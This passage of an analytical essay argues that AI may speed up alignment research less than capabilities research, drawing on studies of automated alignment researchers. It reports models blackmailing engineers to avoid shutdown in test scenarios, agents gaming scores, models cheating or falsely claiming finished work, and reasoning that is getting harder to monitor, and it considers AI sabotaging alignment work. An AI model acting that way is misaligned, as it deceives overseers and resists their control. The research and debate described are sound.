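A pause gives alignment researchers time, but they may need a lot of it. Premise 6 is that AI will speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. If so, alignment research could move faster than it does now and still fall further behind.

Safety depends on how much of the alignment work people have finished when a given capability arrives, not on the calendar date. Suppose researchers are on course to work out by 2032 how to align an AI that outperforms every human scientist. That would be soon enough if such an AI arrived in 2035, but not if it arrived in 2029. If AI brings both dates forward, safety improves only if the alignment date moves by more than the capability date.

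In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up work on capabilities. In the other, better AI helps people handle the next, more capable AI safely. Carlsmith is most scared of scenarios in which the capabilities loop takes off while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

### Reasons to expect a lag

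Success is harder to measure in alignment research than in capabilities research. Someone who wants a model to write better code can train it, test it on coding problems and see whether the score rises. Alignment researchers most want to know whether an AI would do serious harm if it had the chance, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that they can't observe this directly, because giving it the chance would be too dangerous. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and probes of a model's internal activity, and then judge what the results imply about real use.

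A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that a company can ultimately check its capability research against its revenue, but people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. The commenter adds that a company can recover from a failed capability project and try again, but may not be able to after an alignment failure. The commenter concludes that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and that no amount of effort on automating alignment can remove that risk.

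Some alignment problems appear only in more capable systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models but left a gap once the models could use tools and act by themselves. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Researchers would have had trouble finding this fault in a model that could only chat.

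New faults also have no benchmarks at first, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) notes that AI agents doing alignment research have nothing to optimise until someone builds one. Some alignment work may therefore have to wait until a dangerous capability has almost arrived.

Much of the work also has to happen in order. In the experiments behind that paper, agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only about 30 minutes to train on one chip. But some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. A series of 100 experiments, each building on the last, takes about two days if each experiment takes half an hour, but ten months if each takes three days. More chips would let researchers run several series at once but wouldn't shorten any of them. Capability researchers also have to wait for long training runs, so this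 causes a lag only if alignment depends more on slow experiments. The paper suggests it may, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Alignment research has fewer people and less compute than capability research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Carlsmith adds that because the field is young, AI has few examples of good work to learn from and there are few experts to grade its attempts. The size of the compute gap is unclear because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its own division. Because the field is small, though, its researchers have probably used up fewer of the easy ideas, so extra AI labour could at first bring quicker gains than it does in capability research.

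Alignment research also requires people to trust the AI that helps them. It hardly matters who invented a training method if it raises a model's coding score, but when an AI writes the report concluding that the next model is safe, the conclusion is hard to rely on unless that AI is honest. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of attempts. The rates on ordinary work are probably much lower, but many questions in alignment research may also turn out to have no good answer.

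Carlsmith warns that an AI with hidden aims might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas, and that it could do this while still doing excellent work on capabilities.

### Two four-year programmes

Suppose a capability programme and an alignment programme would each take people four years, and AI does any task it can take over ten times as fast. AI can take over 90 percent of the capability work but only half of the alignment work. By the same reasoning as in the partial-automation formula, the times are

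capabilities: 0.4 + 3.6/10 = 0.76 years

alignment: 2 + 2/10 = 2.2 years

Without AI, the alignment and capability programmes would have finished on the same day. With AI, the alignment programme finishes almost 22 months sooner than it would have, but 17 months after the capability programme. Anyone who watched only the alignment programme would see a great success and miss this lag. If the alignment programme's human and automated tasks are evenly mixed, it is only about a third complete when the capability programme ends.

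The table varies the share of alignment work that AI can do and keeps everything else the same.

| Share of alignment work AI can do | Length of the alignment programme | Alignment work done when capabilities are finished | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 years | 35% | 17 months |
| 70% | 1.5 years | 51% | 9 months |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 68% | 4 months |
| 90% | 0.76 years | 100% | None |
| 95% | 0.58 years | 100% | 2 months ahead |

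Faster AI makes the lag worse. If AI were 100 times as fast as people instead of ten, the capability programme would take about five months, but the alignment programme would still take two years because people would still have to do half of the work.

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows how large either programme is. The example also assumes that developers can finish the capability work without any of the alignment work, which is too pessimistic, because an AI that ignores instructions or fakes its results is a bad product and a bad researcher. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard to check AI's work wherever poor checking holds back profitable automation, and some of what they learn should carry over to alignment. He isn't fully reassured, because that knowledge could arrive too late in an explosion.

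### The plan to let AI do the work

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then run it on a huge scale. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

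OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out in July 2023 to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, lasted less than a year. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and moved to Anthropic. In December 2026, seven months before the four years were due to end, the problem was still unsolved.

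Carlsmith borrows Leike's term "minimum viable product" (MVP) for an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence. He now thinks this was the wrong question, because people may only need to align an MVP, which can help with the rest. Building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier.

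Carlsmith also expects that somebody will probably have an AI capable of first-rate alignment research before people lose control. An AI that could take control from people could probably do such research too, partly because it would eventually face the alignment problem with its own successors. The difficulty would be getting it to do the research safely. However, Carlsmith claims only that there would be "at least some period" when people had such an AI and were still in control, and in a fast explosion that period could be very short.

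### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues, including Leike, tested part of this plan in the April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap. They chose a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot answers, and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. The goal is for the stronger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels.

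The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct labels. The human researchers' best score of 0.23 would then mean 64.6 percent accuracy, and the agents' 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent.

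Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. Each had an isolated workspace in which it could propose ideas, train models and analyse the results, and the agents shared findings on a forum. The researchers let the agents choose their own steps because a fixed workflow had done worse in early trials. Besides the question and the scoring rule, the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction, because without these directions the agents soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress.

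The comparison with people was also uneven. The two researchers only tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and together worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in a week of eight-hour days. But an hour of an agent's work cost only about $22, and a company could buy many more hours.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they had not used while developing it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried a third method with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they applied it poorly, because they tried only one way to extract the model's judgements. But they also warn that the agents tend to exploit quirks of particular models and data.

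The agents sometimes cheated. They could submit unlimited answers, so they changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a broader test from August 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities were disqualified. For every fault, the agents' leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times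 as large.

For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also proposed ideas. The agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

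Cheating was rarer this time. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The paper reports none of the 39 as a success. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The most important result for premise 6 may be a small trial in the full paper, in which a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model reached 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best method used only about 2,400 examples.

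If this result holds up, AI could speed up a large part of alignment training as much as it speeds up capability work. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to judge its success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also leaves open whether such gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

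Researchers do nearly all alignment work on computers, which gives it another advantage over protective work such as making vaccines. Chan and colleagues think defences could keep pace with threats in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. Alignment research is largely digital too, so no physical constraint forces it to fall behind.

### Could people check the results?

The agents did well on problems with a score. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with ideas to designing scores that agents can't game. The dispute is about alignment questions that nobody has a good way to score.

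Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some research, including much capability research, just by checking whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is right, and humanity has a good record of doing this. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, people mostly have to rely on thinking about it, and their record is much weaker.

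A lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating. He is less optimistic about the conceptual part. He would automate the experimental part first, then use a huge amount of automated experimental work to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could study how an AI behaves on questions they know the answers to, and learn to predict its behavior when they don't know the answer.

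Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think using AI to do alignment research could fail even if the AI has no hidden aims. Alignment research ends in a judgement that the next model is safe enough to use, and that judgement is hard to check however good the experiments are. They worry that the AI could produce convincing research with errors that nobody notices.

AI's errors may be harder to spot than people's. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain are likely to be those that reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that few people would look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI may also produce arguments that nobody can follow, or so many papers that reviewers have to rush. Similarly, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its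 software development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Even well-conducted studies can together support a false conclusion if they rely on the same mistaken theory. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims, and each study would miss a scheming model 30 percent of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every study miss a scheming model. The chance that all ten would miss it is then at least 10 percent. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share a mistaken theory because they have the same training.

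Other sciences usually correct such mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium, the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. An alignment mistake could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone corrects the mistake. The mistake could also spread, because each AI helps assess its successor in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. If every assessment had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 40 percent.

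Wen and colleagues, by contrast, needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with those methods themselves. But they expect that if developers reward AI only for results, it will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify, so they suggest also training it to keep its work understandable.

AI can also help people check AI. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides until the dispute comes down to one step that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some steps will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods can't properly combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine such help enabling average online workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

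Researchers also disagree about how strongly an AI's success on easier questions supports trusting it on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't measure this unless they can already grade answers to the harder questions. That seems right for direct measurement, but scientists often trust a theory beyond the cases they have tested once enough of its surprising predictions have proved correct. Nobody has such a theory of how AI systems generalise from their training.

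The 2026 experiments support Carlsmith's optimism about known faults with good tests. They provide much less evidence about whether people could trust an AI's verdict on its successor, because in every case people had chosen what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. The results would show which kinds of error get past reviewers.

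### How well alignment methods worked in late 2026

Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail show how hard it can be to tell whether a method has worked. Kutasov and colleagues first trained an older model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more data lowered it to about 1 percent.

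A less obvious method, training on examples in which the AI thoughtfully advises a user facing a moral dilemma but doesn't have to act itself, worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning.

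This is progress, because a company can't train its AI on every situation in which it might misbehave. Training directly on cases like the test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. An automated researcher that optimised only the blackmail score would have reported success despite this misbehaviour.

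Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over to new situations, but researchers still can't reliably predict which ones will.

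Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. The change makes sense if dangerous AI may arrive soon, but it leaves less effort for the slow, basic research that could explain how AI systems generalise.

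One reason for the change at Anthropic is that an existing safety method may be getting weaker. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor the network's internal activity directly.

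The trouble with written reasoning suggests that the example of the two programmes, in which finished alignment work never needs redoing, is too optimistic. More capable models can make a working safety method obsolete, and alignment researchers would then have to replace old tools as well as build new ones.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Both views can be reasonable, because today's alignment methods have only had to work on models whose mistakes people can usually recognise.

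### What a head start would need

In the two-programme example, alignment research finishes 17 months after capabilities research. Starting alignment research earlier can close this gap, but the benefit depends on how people use the extra time. If they spend 17 months on alignment tasks that AI can't take over, both programmes finish together. If they spend two years on tasks that AI could do later, they save only about ten weeks, and alignment still finishes 15 months late.

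People should therefore start with the work that is likely to be hardest for AI, such as deciding what evidence would justify deploying a superhuman model. Wen and colleagues similarly argue for handing well-defined problems to AI so that researchers can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ideas.

Starting alignment research early can't help with faults that nobody can observe yet. Suppose the last year of the alignment programme requires experiments on the finished AI, and AI can do half of that year's work. Even if people have completed everything else, they would need nearly seven months after the AI arrives. During that time, the developer would have to keep the AI tightly contained and not let it build a successor.

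A company could also reserve a share of its AI labour for alignment. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for directing the labour of the most advanced systems towards safety. More labour alone would achieve little in the example. If AI did its half of the alignment work 20 times as fast as people instead of ten, the programme would still take 2.1 years. The reserved labour could instead be used to increase the share of work that AI can safely do, by building better tests for known faults, finding unknown faults and improving how people check research. Raising that share from 50 to 80 percent would cut the lag from 17 months to four.

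The reserved share would also have to survive competition inside the company. OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of its existing compute, and the team's leader still complained of shortages. A public commitment with outside audits would be harder to abandon quietly.

Slower capability growth could also close the gap. If AI made capability tasks only twice as fast but alignment tasks still ten times as fast, both programmes would take 2.2 years. The possible restrictions Ord lists include compulsory pauses at set capability levels. The 60-day waiting period modelled earlier would delay superintelligence by only about four months, so closing the 17-month gap would require a much stricter restriction.

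Such a limit would have to leave alignment research free to continue, since slowing alignment and capabilities research equally would not change which finishes first. Inspectors might struggle to tell the two apart. For example, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the AI more useful for the company's next capabilities project.
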